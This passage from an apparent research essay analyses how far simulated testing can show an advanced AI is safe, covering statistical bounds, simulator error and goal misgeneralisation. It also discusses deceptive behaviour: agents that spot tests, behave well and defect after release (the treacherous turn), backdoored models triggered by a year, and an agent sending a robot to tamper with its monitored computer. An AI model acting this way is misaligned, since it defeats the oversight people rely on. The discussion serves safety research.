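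Another approach is to extrapolate from test results. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, even when no harmful answer appears. They fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Such forecasts would be useful to a developer about to release a chatbot, but they assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. For an AGI, designers would also need to extend the curve far beyond this hundredfold increase in queries.

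Designers can also choose tests that separate safe agents from dangerous ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. If harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 seem equally likely at first, 520 clean tests reduce the probability of the higher rate only to about 44%. A test that brings out harm in 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones is far more informative. One clean result divides the odds that the system is dangerous by nine, while it would take about 4,400 ordinary tests to shift the odds between the two harm rates by the same factor.

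Such a test might simulate someone about to switch the agent off. The 90% and 10% figures are hard to establish because the designers need agents that they already know to be safe or unsafe. Without those figures, an agent's good behavior in a frightening scenario could mean only that the scenario wouldn't tempt any agent to misbehave.

### Choosing among many candidates

Hibbard's proposal compares several objectives, and the 3/n rule applies to one chosen in advance. Suppose there are $N$ candidates and each gets $n$ runs. A candidate with a harm rate above $\varepsilon$ has a chance of at most about $e^{-\varepsilon n}$ of a clean record, so the chance that any such candidate gets one is at most $Ne^{-\varepsilon n}$. If designers want this to be no more than $\delta$, the bound becomes

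$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{n}$$

The table uses $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 clean runs for each candidate.

| Number of candidates | Bound | Failures allowed in a million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0/n | 300 |
| 10 | 5.3/n | 530 |
| 100 | 7.6/n | 760 |
| 1,000 | 9.9/n | 990 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.8/n | 1,680 |

The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, so comparing a thousand candidates requires only about 3.3 times as many runs per candidate as testing one. But automated searches can consider far more. A designer who could pick any objective expressible in 1,000 bits, about 125 letters of text, would have $2^{1000}$ candidates. Keeping the bound below 0.1% would then take about 696,000 runs per candidate. For an objective stored in a large neural network, the bound is too weak to be useful.

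An example with fewer candidates shows what goes wrong without the correction. If 100 objectives each do harm in 1% of runs and each is tested 200 times, the chance that a given objective has 200 clean runs is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13.4%. About 13 of the objectives will therefore show no harm, though they are no safer than the other 87. If the true rate is 2%, there is an 83% chance that at least one candidate passes. The 3/n rule would wrongly put that candidate's risk below 1.5%, while the corrected formula gives an upper bound of 3.8%.

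The simplest remedy is to choose a candidate using one set of runs and then test it on a fresh set. Because the designers choose the candidate before the new runs begin, its bound returns to 3/n, however large the original search was. If it fails and they test the runner-up, they have had two chances at a clean record and should use about 3.7/n. If they keep testing candidates until one passes, they are searching again, and the bound must rise with each candidate they test.

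Averages have the same bias as clean records. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) analyse the practice of estimating the value of several options and choosing the one with the highest estimate. That estimate is likely to be too high. With three equally good options and errors that follow a bell curve, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Optimizer's curse*, which takes the figure from their paper. With 30 options, the excess is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

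The Bayesian remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected before the simulation. If the true health scores of candidate objectives vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 1, and the simulated estimates have errors of the same size, a measured score of 54 should count as 52. If the errors are twice as large, it should count as 50.8. Designers who skip this step favour candidates with erratic results, because those are more likely to get an undeserved high score.

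The problem also arises outside AI safety. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) use refugee matching as a case study and warn that evaluating a policy with a model estimated from data tends to exaggerate the policy's benefits. With a perfect simulator, running four times as many simulations halves the random error, but more runs don't correct a score that measures the wrong thing.

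### Futures built to look good

Stuart Armstrong, one of the three researchers who analysed oracle AIs, described what can happen when the score depends on human approval. A search through every possible future for the one that looks best to human judges can pick a terrible one. Some terrible futures look better than the good ones because they give up none of their good appearance for the sake of anything else. Armstrong calls such a future a siren world if somebody designed it to fool the judges, and a marketing world if nobody designed it and the search simply found it. The argument needs only marketing worlds, so it doesn't depend on a deceitful AI.

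The larger the search, the more likely the judges are to choose a disaster that looks good. Say one future in a million is acceptable and one in a billion is a disaster that looks better than any acceptable future. A random sample of ten million futures will contain about ten acceptable ones and have a 1% chance of containing a deceptive one. A sample of ten billion will contain about 10,000 acceptable futures and ten deceptive ones, and the judges will choose one of the ten. Armstrong therefore recommends limited searches that stop at a good enough result.

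A smaller search can be large enough to include an acceptable future but too small to include a deceptive one, even though it doesn't contain a higher proportion of good futures. Such a size exists only if deceptive futures are much rarer than acceptable ones, and nobody has measured whether they are.

In Hibbard's visualisations, people explore a simulated world through icons and colours and then decide whether they like it. A disaster with attractive icons could win their approval, but the process does little to favour one. Hibbard's agent searches for futures that score well on its own objective, and the designers' approval plays no part in that search. Bostrom's pi machine would gain nothing by making farmland covered in hardware look pleasant. The designers choose only among the candidate objectives, and choosing among 20 is very weak selection. If one objective in a billion led to a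 deceptive future, the chance that a random list of 20 included it would be one in 50 million.

This reply fails if the candidates were themselves found by searching for what people approve of. Suppose developers train an agent on people's ratings of simulated futures, then show its best future to similar people. Before the designers see one future, training may have tried billions of variations and selected for how good they look. Hibbard's preferred objective, learned from human values, could have the same problem if the data consist of people's reactions to what they are shown. In that case, his distinction between an agent's objective and the viewers' approval offers much less protection.

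The statistics that Hibbard's system calculates can help because they also cover places viewers never visit. Designers could select candidates by health and wealth, and keep other measures, such as how many people can still change jobs or criticise the AGI in public, for final checks. A future that merely looked healthy and wealthy could pass those checks only by luck. If it had a 10% chance of passing each of five independent checks, its chance of passing all five would be 1 in 100,000.

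The checks are unlikely to be fully independent, though. If the system mistakes mannequins for people, every statistic about people may be wrong in the same way. Designers also have to avoid using the checks repeatedly to pick new candidates, since each rejection gives the search more information about how to pass.

### Undecidability

Some arguments against testing do not depend on the number of runs. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021) that strict containment of a superintelligence would require simulating a program that can run every other program, on input as complex as the world. They consider this infeasible in both theory and practice.

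The theoretical part relies on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. A checker that could always determine whether a program will do harm would solve this problem, so no such checker can exist. To any program, we could add an instruction to open a dam above a town as soon as the program stops. If the original program is harmless while it runs, the modified program does harm exactly when the original stops, so the checker would also determine whether the original stops.

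The proof rules out a checker that is right about every program, but designers need to approve only one. They can restrict themselves to programs simple enough to analyse and reject any that the checker cannot classify. This will reject some safe programs, which reduces the designers' options but creates no danger. Today's large neural networks are too complex for this approach, and the proof does not show that a useful AGI can be simple enough.

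Limiting the running time answers the problem of undecidability more directly. Whether a program will ever open the dam may be undecidable, but running it for a million steps shows whether it opens the dam in that time. Hibbard's simulations stop at a fixed time, and a low-risk objective is defined over a stated period for the same reason. This also works when chance is involved, since a simulated world that uses 20 coin tosses has about a million possible runs, and a computer can try them all.

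In practice, trying every possible run quickly becomes impossible. With 300 coin tosses there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ runs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Designers would have to try a sample, so the 3/n rule would apply again. Undecidability therefore adds little to the practical limits on a test with an end date. It remains an obstacle for anyone who wants a guarantee about an AGI that will operate forever.

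### Different goals with the same test record

Designers may also be unable to infer an agent's goal from safe simulations, because several goals can fit the same behaviour, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Suppose the coffee robot has taken the long way round in every simulation, and the cat was always asleep in the hall. The robot may have learned to avoid cats, but it may equally have learned to avoid the hall, or anything furry. All of these goals produce the same behaviour in the test, but if the cat moves to the kitchen, a robot that avoids the hall will behave differently from one that avoids cats.

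The statistical bound still holds, because it applies whatever the agent's goal is. If the real cat sleeps in the kitchen on 1% of days, a perfect simulator will put it there on about 100 of 10,000 simulated days, and a robot that only avoids the hall will probably hit the cat at least once. The untested situations that matter are those too rare to appear in the runs and those that arise only after the simulated period. An AGI could create some of these later situations itself, as the pi machine would once it could manage without people.

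Researchers have produced this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, in experiments. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the best-known case, which uses the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end. Similarly, agents trained in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.

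A third experiment is more directly relevant to the worry about instrumental goals. Agents had to collect keys to open chests, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents collected all the keys, although they could use only half of them. They had learned to pursue keys, which had only been a means to the reward. An AGI that learned in the same way to gather money or computing power might keep gathering them after it had enough.

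*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general condition behind these cases. If the training situations fit both the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that competently pursues the different goal in new situations. The result does not show how often this happens, and an agent can also learn the intended goal from ambiguous data.

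Dhoot and colleagues trained Qwen models to be cautious, but those trained on one question format often failed in another. These models may have learned a pattern in the questions instead of an attitude to risk, or the new format may have confused them. Character training carried over better, which suggests that developers can influence which of the possible goals a model learns.

Underdetermination is a worse problem for trained models than for the agents in Hibbard's equations, because designers have to infer a trained model's goal from its behaviour. An agent that behaves well only because it recognises the test is an extreme case, since more runs of the same test would never expose it.

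For ordinary misgeneralisation, designers can test situations in which the agent's likely goals would lead to different behaviour, for example by moving the coin or giving the agent more keys than it needs. To show with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 1% in each of 1,000 such situations, they would need about 990 runs without harm in each, or 990,000 in total. This is feasible if each run takes little compute, but the tests cover only the situations the designers think of.

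## Differences between the simulated world and the real one

No designer will have the perfect simulator assumed in the last section. A program that learns about society by watching it, as in Hibbard's design, will get some probabilities wrong, and simulators built by hand simplify friction, light, timing and people. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveys 235 studies of this problem and finds that a simulator can create false confidence by hiding failures that would happen in reality, or false alarms by showing failures that wouldn't. A false alarm about an AGI's objective might lead the designers to reject a good candidate. False confidence could do far more harm, so it matters how much false confidence a small error in the simulator can produce.

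### How small errors add up

For each situation and action, a simulator gives probabilities for what happens next. The total variation distance between these and the true probabilities is the largest difference between the two probabilities of any single event. If the simulator gives a pump a 2% chance of failing tomorrow and the true chance is 3%, the distance is at least 0.01. Let ε be the largest such distance for any situation and action.

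Now imagine the same agent acting in the simulated world and the real one side by side. At each step the two sets of probabilities overlap by at least 1 − ε, so we can pair the random draws in such a way that both worlds produce the same event with at least that probability. As long as the worlds agree, the agent has seen the same things in both and acts the same way in both. The chance that they agree for all $T$ steps is therefore at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. A real run can end in harm while its simulated twin does not only if the two have parted, so

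$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{harm}) \;\le\; P_{\text{sim}}(\text{harm}) + 1-(1-\varepsilon)^T \;\le\; P_{\text{sim}}(\text{harm}) + T\varepsilon$$

The table shows how far real harm could exceed simulated harm when ε is 0.0001.

| Steps | Simple bound, $T\varepsilon$ | Tighter bound, $1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.63 |

At 10,000 steps the simple bound is uninformative, because it is at least 1 and no probability exceeds 1. An agent that acts once a minute takes that many steps in a week.

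Researchers call results of this kind simulation lemmas. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses the overlap argument to bound errors in an agent's expected reward. Lobel and Parr point out that the standard proof in effect lets a simulator misplace more than 100% of the probability, which makes its bound useless over long periods. They also use a pair of two-state worlds to show that nobody can improve on their own bound without knowing more about the error. The same is true for harm. If the real world has a 1 in 10,000 chance at each step of a disaster that the simulator leaves out, the probability of harm is zero in the simulation, but in the real world it is 9.5% after 1,000 steps and 63% after 10,000.

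This limits what harmless simulated runs can show about the real world. After 10,000 harmless runs of 1,000 steps each, the 3/n rule puts the probability of harm in simulation below 0.03%, but with ε at 0.0001 the upper limit on the probability of real harm is still about 9.5%. Another million runs would barely lower that limit, because nearly all of it comes from differences between the simulator and the real world. To reduce that part to 0.03% as well, ε would have to be about 0.0000003.

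Measuring ε is also laborious. Designers would need to observe a situation in the real world about 30,000 times to show that an event missing from the simulator occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such cases.

### Where the simulator has to be right

The bound is a worst case, and many simulator errors do no damage. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly but can still evaluate every policy correctly, unless the agent notices that the static is missing and works out that it is in a test.

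For the side-by-side argument, the simulator needs to be accurate only in situations that the agent reaches. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states a version of the lemma that averages the error over the situations the agent visits in simulation. But designers can usually measure the error only on the data they have. For that case, *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version with an extra term, which grows as the tested agent's behaviour becomes less like the behaviour that produced the data. This term would be large for an AGI that manages a whole city, because it would behave very differently from the one-person surrogates that supply Hibbard's data.

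A capable agent makes this worse, because it looks for the best plan and an error can make a bad plan look best. Suppose the coffee robot can choose among 100 routes. Its world model is right about 99 of them, but on the last it represents a closed glass door as an open doorway. A robot that picked routes at random would hit the glass on 1% of trips, but one that picked the shortest route would hit it every time, because the imaginary doorway makes that route look shortest. Dann and colleagues point out more generally that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial step, which an agent can learn to visit repeatedly.

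One proposal is to train the simulator against a program that searches for the policy whose simulated and real values differ most. The simulator then learns from real data about the situations that policy leads to. In experiments, this reduced prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. With an AGI, though, collecting the data could mean trying out the dangerous behaviour in the real world.

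*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that when an agent can adjust its policy continuously, a simulator will rank some worse policy above a better one unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does or rates them all the same. Designers therefore can't have a simulator that gives only some unequal policies the same rating and never reverses the order of any others. This holds even among policies that are close to the best. If designers compare only a short list of candidate policies, a reversal is possible but not inevitable.

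The paper also gives a limit on how large a reversal can be. Suppose a policy scores 1 for every harmless step and the simulator's error is again 0.0001. With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible total is 100. If one policy scores higher in the simulator and another scores higher in reality, their leads cannot both exceed about 1 point. With a discount factor of 0.999, the highest total is 1,000 and the limit rises to about 91 points.

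Experiments also suggest that short horizons help. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested an agent that plans a short way ahead and replans after every step. On the one control task examined for this problem, its predicted and actual scores differed little. *WoVR* (2026) describes how early errors accumulate over long horizons when robots train inside a learned model. Eventually the model predicts success where a real attempt would fail, and the robot learns to pursue that imaginary success. *WoVR* reduces the problem by starting some of the predicted sequences shortly before a decisive moment. Designers could test an AGI in short stretches too, but a short run would miss a harm that comes only after a long build-up, as with Bostrom's pi machine, unless the run happened to start near the end of that build-up.

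### An agent tested inside its own model

In Hibbard's 2012 equations, the agent plans with the same model that generates its test world. The probabilities it assigns to events are therefore correct in the test, even if they are wrong in the real world. Over many runs, the agent's average score will match the value it calculated before the first step.

The coffee robot shows the effect if its objective subtracts 1 for hitting the cat and its model puts the chance of an accident in the hall at 1% when the real chance is 30%. The robot estimates that the short route through the hall is worth 0.80 and the long one 0.66, so it takes the short route. It hits the cat about once in 100 trips in a test world built from its own model, but about 30 times in 100 in the real house. A test world built separately, with an accurate model of the cat, would have shown the higher accident rate in advance.

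Hibbard's test can expose an agent's bad aims but not its mistaken beliefs about its world. This is a serious gap, but it has the advantage that designers can rule out such mistakes as the cause of a disaster in the simulation.

Hibbard's claim that the simulations don't have to be accurate predictions is true only in a weaker form. The simulations are meant to show what the agent would try to bring about, but that depends on what it thinks is possible. If the model contains no way to sway an election, an objective that would reward doing so looks harmless. The agent keeps learning once deployed, and it may find the way that the model left out. A simulated catastrophe is still reason enough to reject an objective, but approving one requires a model that includes the harmful opportunities the agent will find in reality. In his book, Hibbard suggests that designers estimate the error in the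 learned model and let the agent act only when they are confident enough, which means that the model does need some accuracy.

The book also allows the tested agent to be any rule for choosing actions, so the agent could use its own model. For example, designers could train two models on separate halves of the data, then let the agent plan with one and use the other as the test world. This would catch errors that arise by chance in one half, but both models would still lack any information missing from both halves.

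### What physical tests have found

Designers can also measure the gap directly by running the same tests in both worlds and finding what share of simulated passes fail in the real one. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this share the false clearance risk and measures it for AI-controlled smart homes. A public simulator approved all 240 trials in which a fixed plan switched a light on or off. The researchers then ran the same trials on lights in a real home and judged them by four standards.

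| Standard | Failed in reality after passing in simulation |
|---|---|
| The command has completed when the controller checks | 240 of 240 |
| The system reports the light's correct state | 20 of 240 |
| A camera sees that the light has changed | 42 of 240 |
| The light is in the correct state once everything has settled | 0 of 240 |

The false clearance risk was 100%, 8%, 17.5% or zero, depending on the standard. The failures that the camera caught all involved switching a light off and checking within a quarter of a second, before the real light had gone dark. These failures were harmless, but the same gap could matter for a heater on a smart plug.

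The method also gives no verdict when the evidence is poor. A session counts only if the camera can first distinguish a lit lamp from an unlit one, and changing daylight made several sessions invalid. A trial with missing evidence counts as an abstention, which is excluded from the failure rate but included in the published totals. Hibbard's statistics could use a similar rule. If his system cannot recognise people in a simulated future, it should report their health as unknown, because a count of zero sick people would be misleading.

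Zhan and colleagues repeated part of the audit at two other sites, over 200 trials, and found no false clearances. Devices there reported a new state only after confirming it. The cameras could not time changes that took less than a second, so the method abstained on those. The results from the first home are therefore a poor guide to other homes, let alone an AGI.

Some of the failures were predictable. The team used its earlier measurements to forecast which passes would fail, and finalized the forecast before testing a new arrangement in which opening a door switched on a lamp. The passes in this test came from the home's real software running virtual devices, not from the simulator. By the camera's standard, 7 of 36 passes failed in one set of trials and 31 of 96 in another. The forecast beat a simpler one in all eleven sessions, but under controlled lighting a plain record of each device's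 past delays usually did better.

A second simulator added nothing because its results matched the first's on every case both could evaluate, and it had the same blind spots. Requiring clearance from both lowered the false clearance risk by 1.25 percentage points, but only because the second simulator was too coarse to evaluate a quarter of the cases. Training two models on similar data may therefore not solve the shared-model problem.

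Comparisons between candidates may transfer to the real world better than failure rates do. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a team at Google DeepMind used a video-generating model to predict what a two-armed robot would do under eight versions of its control policy. The policies do not use the video model to plan, so they can make mistakes in its simulations. The team checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. It also revealed potentially unsafe behaviour in scenes edited to include hazards, and the team reproduced examples on a real robot. A designer could have used these simulations to choose a good policy, but not to estimate its failure rate.

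Tests of automated driving have directly measured how often a simulator wrongly predicts safety. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) had a car turn right while a pedestrian dummy crossed hesitantly, first in simulation and then on a test track. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track, and none ended in a collision. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track. The simulator was wrong more often when it predicted danger than when it predicted safety, which is the safer kind of error.

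All these tests lasted seconds or minutes, but an AGI would act for years. Developers have begun to measure similar prediction errors for language models, but there is no settled way to infer a real safety record from a simulated one. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) give an example of formal reasoning about how the two correspond and call it a first step.

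### Model variants and safety factors

Holtman uses bridge design to explain how engineers in older fields build safe things with imperfect models. A designer turns the drawing of a bridge into a computer model made of many small connected pieces, then creates many variants with different but plausible weather, earthquakes and traffic. In every variant, the force on each piece of a steel beam must stay below the strength of the steel divided by a safety factor, say 3.

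The factor covers several kinds of uncertainty. The manufacturer has good figures for how much the strength of the steel varies. Records of past storms help predict future ones, but are less useful for predicting the extremes. Feedback loops, in which wind makes the deck sway and traffic reacts to the swaying, are the hardest to estimate. A factor of 3 can't be derived from science alone, so Holtman describes the choice as the product of a safety culture, meaning the written and unwritten rules by which a profession makes such decisions. These rules reflect values as well as evidence. For example, car engineers accept more deaths per kilometre than aircraft engineers do.

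Roboticists also use simulator variants, a practice called domain randomisation. If the real world lies within ε of at least one variant, the model-error bound implies that real harm is at most the harm in the worst variant plus $T\varepsilon$. Designers therefore need an objective that passes in every variant and a collection in which at least one variant is a good match for the real world, rather than a single nearly perfect simulator.

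The designers also have to choose the variants carefully, because the worst one may lie in the middle of the range. If the coffee robot knows the chance of an accident, it uses the hall whenever that chance is below about 17%. Variants with chances of 1%, 30% and 40% would produce at most one accident in 100 trips, but a variant with 16% would produce about 16. If the designers vary the chance while the robot still believes it is 1%, they will see up to 40 accidents. Variants in which the robot knows the chance test its objective, and variants in which it doesn't know test what happens when its beliefs are wrong, so a thorough test needs both.

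A safety factor works well on a quantity that the simulator represents, such as the force on a beam, but less well on the probability of harm. Designers could require simulated harm to be no more than a third of the acceptable level, which would protect them if the simulator underestimated every risk by up to a factor of 3. But the factor gives no protection against a disaster that the simulator leaves out, because the simulated risk of that disaster is zero and tripling it still gives zero. For an objective, it can even be unclear which direction is safer, as it was with the reward for electric cars in Holtman's simulated factory.

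Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that removing one difference between a simulator and reality, or adding real recordings, doesn't by itself show that a test would have the same result in both.

### Prediction failures and people who react

Holtman gives two examples of differences that can remain after designers have added variants and margins. In both, an AGI runs a car factory from a computer in a separate building. Sensors monitor the five metres of empty space around the computer, and the agent's reward function subtracts a large penalty if anything enters that space. This protects the computer as long as the agent predicts the penalty correctly.

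In the first example, the agent considers painting pink polka dots on one of its robots and sending it to tamper with the computer, so that the count of finished cars goes up. It has no record of how the sensors respond to a robot with pink polka dots, and it wrongly estimates the chance of a penalty at 0.027% per time step. It sends the robot, the tampering corrupts its software, and the factory explodes. Holtman considers this chain of errors unlikely and thinks simulations could help estimate the risk, since the physics of a large object entering a building is fairly simple.

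In the second example, the agent changes the factory's equipment to speed up production. It fails to foresee that the change will start a subtle runaway process, which blows up the factory 20 minutes later. Holtman expects this risk to be harder to estimate, for the same reason that oscillations in a bridge are hard to estimate.

Hibbard's test could expose the problem in the first case but not the second. In the first, designers would see a robot tampering with the computer and could reject the objective even though the simulated alarm stayed silent. In the second, they would see only a factory making more cars. The agent has no bad aim for them to discover, and the explosion never happens in the simulation because the simulated factory is generated by the same inaccurate model that the agent relied on.

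Holtman thinks the gap is hardest to close when an AGI works directly with people. Its designers may understand its learning algorithm completely, but the people around it are still "black box learners", and each side keeps adapting to the other. Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites as a parallel. A policy based on a model of past behaviour can fail because people change their behaviour in response to it.

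Suppose the AGI that runs a city's water supply learns from old records that people use 20% less water after a drought warning, so it starts issuing one every week. In a simulator built from those records, every warning cuts water use by 20%. In the real city, people soon stop believing the warnings and ignore them even when a drought comes. Variants of the simulator in which people save 10% or 30% would have the same flaw. The designers could add variants in which trust declines, but they would have to guess how fast, because the records come from a time when warnings were rare.

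## AI systems that can tell a test from real use

An AGI that recognises the simulation could behave well there and badly afterwards. A clue as small as the missing television static could be enough for the AGI to recognise it. A long series of runs without bad behaviour would then show only how the AGI behaves when it knows that people will judge it.

### Hibbard's case that the agent has no motive to pretend

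Hibbard accepted that a capable agent might work out that it was in a test, but argued that this knowledge would do no harm:

1. The agent does only what raises its utility.
2. Its utility depends only on events inside the simulation, up to the time the simulation ends.
3. Release into the real world comes later, so it cannot affect that utility.

Pretending to be good would therefore gain the agent nothing and would require it to pass up actions that its objective favours. Hibbard warns against picturing the agent as a human prisoner, who would want to escape the simulation because human motives, unlike this agent's, concern the real world.

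Suppose the coffee robot's objective counts only coffee, and its designers will release it only if it never drives through the hall where the cat sleeps. If the objective counts simulated coffee, release is worth nothing to the robot, so it takes the short route through the hall (worth 0.81) instead of the long one (0.66), and the designers see the problem. If the objective counts real coffee, the simulated cups are worth nothing and release might be worth 50, so the robot takes the long route in every test and switches to the short one as soon as it is released.

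The second premise fails for trained models. Developers cannot write a language model's objective, so they cannot define it over simulated events for the test and over real events for deployment. They test and release the same network, whose goals came from training on text and tasks that mostly concern the real world. Hibbard's argument therefore no longer rules out that the model would pretend during the test, although the model might care only about its current task and so have little reason to pretend.

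### The treacherous turn

Bostrom described the opposite possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and called it the treacherous turn. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent has a goal that concerns the real world and conflicts with what its designers want.
2. It understands that they will correct it or shut it down if it reveals this goal, and will give it more freedom if it behaves well.
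3. It expects to achieve more by waiting for that freedom than by acting on its goal now.
4. It can recognise when it is still too weak, or too closely watched, to succeed.

Such an agent behaves well until it is strong enough to win, so its test record looks like a safe agent's. Bostrom adds that a bad agent may appear to improve as it becomes more intelligent, because it gets better at working out what its designers want. The designers could mistake this apparent improvement for evidence that greater intelligence makes AI safer.

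If the designers start with a 20% suspicion that their agent is of this kind, and both kinds of agent always pass, the suspicion should still be 20% after a thousand tests. This requires the agent to be very consistent. If it gives itself away in just 1% of tests, 300 clean results should reduce the suspicion to about 1%. Bostrom's argument is therefore weaker for today's models, which make many mistakes, than for an agent that makes almost none. It also assumes an agent with long-term goals, which training may or may not produce.

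### How much an agent could hide

The possible difference between behaviour in a test and in deployment depends on how well the agent can tell the two apart. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, states this as a bound:

$$\lvert \text{risk in deployment} - \text{risk in test} \rvert \;\le\; B\sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

$R$ is the setting, either test or deployment, and $Z$ is everything the agent observes. $I(Z;R)$ is their mutual information, which measures how much the observations reveal about the setting. $B$ is the largest possible loss, which is 1 if risk means the probability of serious harm.

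The table applies the bound to an agent that sees a single yes-or-no clue and initially considers the two settings equally likely.

| How often the clue is right | Mutual information | Largest gap in probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 51% | 0.0002 | 2 percentage points |
| 60% | 0.020 | 20 points |
| 90% | 0.368 | 86 points |
| 100% | 0.693 | No limit |

After 10,000 harmless runs, the 3/n rule limits the probability of harm in the test to 0.03%. If the agent has a clue that correctly indicates whether it is in a test or in deployment 60% of the time, the probability of harm in deployment could still be about 20%. To guarantee that the two probabilities differ by no more than 0.03 percentage points, the clue would have to be right no more than 50.015% of the time. An agent can also combine weak clues. If it goes by the majority of 25 independent clues, each right 60% of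 the time, it identifies the setting correctly about 85% of the time. With 101 such clues, it is right about 98% of the time.

The bound is a worst case, since an agent that is certain it is in a test may still behave as it would in real use. The proof also assumes that an action does equal harm in tests and in real use. Opening a simulated dam harms no one, so designers have to score the action as if the dam were real.

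Nobody can calculate the mutual information for long interactions with a language model, so Santos-Grueiro instead tried to train models to ignore the clues. A small classifier learned to identify the setting from a model's internal activity, while the model was trained to prevent this. The models had been deliberately given faults, such as writing insecure code only when the prompt gave a certain year. The training reduced these faults without measurable loss of useful ability, but its effects were inconsistent. In one model, the classifier became unable to identify the setting long before the bad behaviour stopped. In other cases, the behaviour stopped while the classifier could still identify the setting. The classifier's failure is therefore poor evidence that a model will behave the same in both settings.

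### Worlds with no information about ours

Designers could also keep the agents from learning that anything exists outside the test. Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, proposed this in 2022 and called it a "simbox", short for simulation sandbox. The agents grow up in a simulated world and learn only from it. The world might resemble an early period of history or a fantasy game, with no computers and no knowledge of computer science, so the agents would have no reason to suspect a simulation. The designers could then watch how the agents treat one another and keep the designs that produce the most altruistic ones.

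A simbox is the reverse of Hibbard's test, which fills the simulated world with as much information about ours as possible. It prevents strategic pretence, but it also leaves out much of what designers want to test. For example, an agent raised in a medieval village cannot show how it would run a modern city's water supply. The method also cannot be used for language models trained on internet text, which includes discussion of AI tests.

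Agents from a simbox would eventually have to enter the real world, and they would probably notice. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a smart AI could be highly confident it had left the simulation. The real world would be the first it had seen whose simple physical laws also explained the AI itself, whereas a simulated world would look like a video game with an AI added to it. The agent's behavior before release would still be valid evidence, since it did not know of an outside world then, but the designers would never have seen it act with the knowledge it will have after release.

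If the designers release only the learning code and run it again on real data, the new agent may acquire different goals. For instance, the CoinRun agents might have learned to pursue the coin if the same code had trained them on more varied levels.

Cannell replies that a simbox tests a design and a training method rather than one particular agent. Many runs in worlds of differing complexity should show how altruism changes as agents become more capable, and designers could use the trend to predict what happens after release. This is reasonable if the trend is smooth and the real world is not too much more complex than the simulated ones. But the trend may not be smooth, since Pan and colleagues' traffic agents changed their behaviour suddenly at a certain size.

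### Tests that never stop

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in 2018 that an emergency off switch comes too late, because people would press it only after a system had gone wrong. They proposed building continual testing into the system. A component they call an ethical core would generate scenarios, run the system's decision-making in simulated worlds and check for deviant behaviour. Careful design of the scenarios and the system's memory would keep the system from learning that the component existed.

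One advantage is that the tests would continue as the system learned, so they could catch goals that changed after deployment. If the system came to suspect hidden tests, they might also deter it. Suppose an agent sees a chance to misbehave and thinks there is a probability $q$ that the chance is a test. It gains $G$ if the chance is real and loses $L$ if it is a test, because its designers will retrain it. It misbehaves if

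$$(1-q)\,G > q\,L$$

With $G = 10$ and $L = 40$, the agent behaves as long as it thinks that more than 20% of such chances are tests. If the chance is to take permanent control and $G$ rises to 10,000, the designers would have to make it believe that more than 99.6% of such chances are tests. Hidden testing therefore deters minor misconduct much more easily than a takeover. An agent that behaves well only because it suspects a test also has the same record as a safe agent, so a good record would not justify ending the tests.

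### Measuring evaluation awareness

Researchers can measure evaluation awareness in existing models, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used for real. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, measured it in several models. The models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. A second language model played the users and produced the computer system's replies.

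To measure awareness, the researchers counted how often a model spontaneously mentioned that it might be in a test. They also asked models directly, either by showing them two transcripts and asking which was more likely to come from a test, or by questioning them after a session. Counting mentions probably underestimates awareness, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Asking directly may overestimate it, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about the question while it works.

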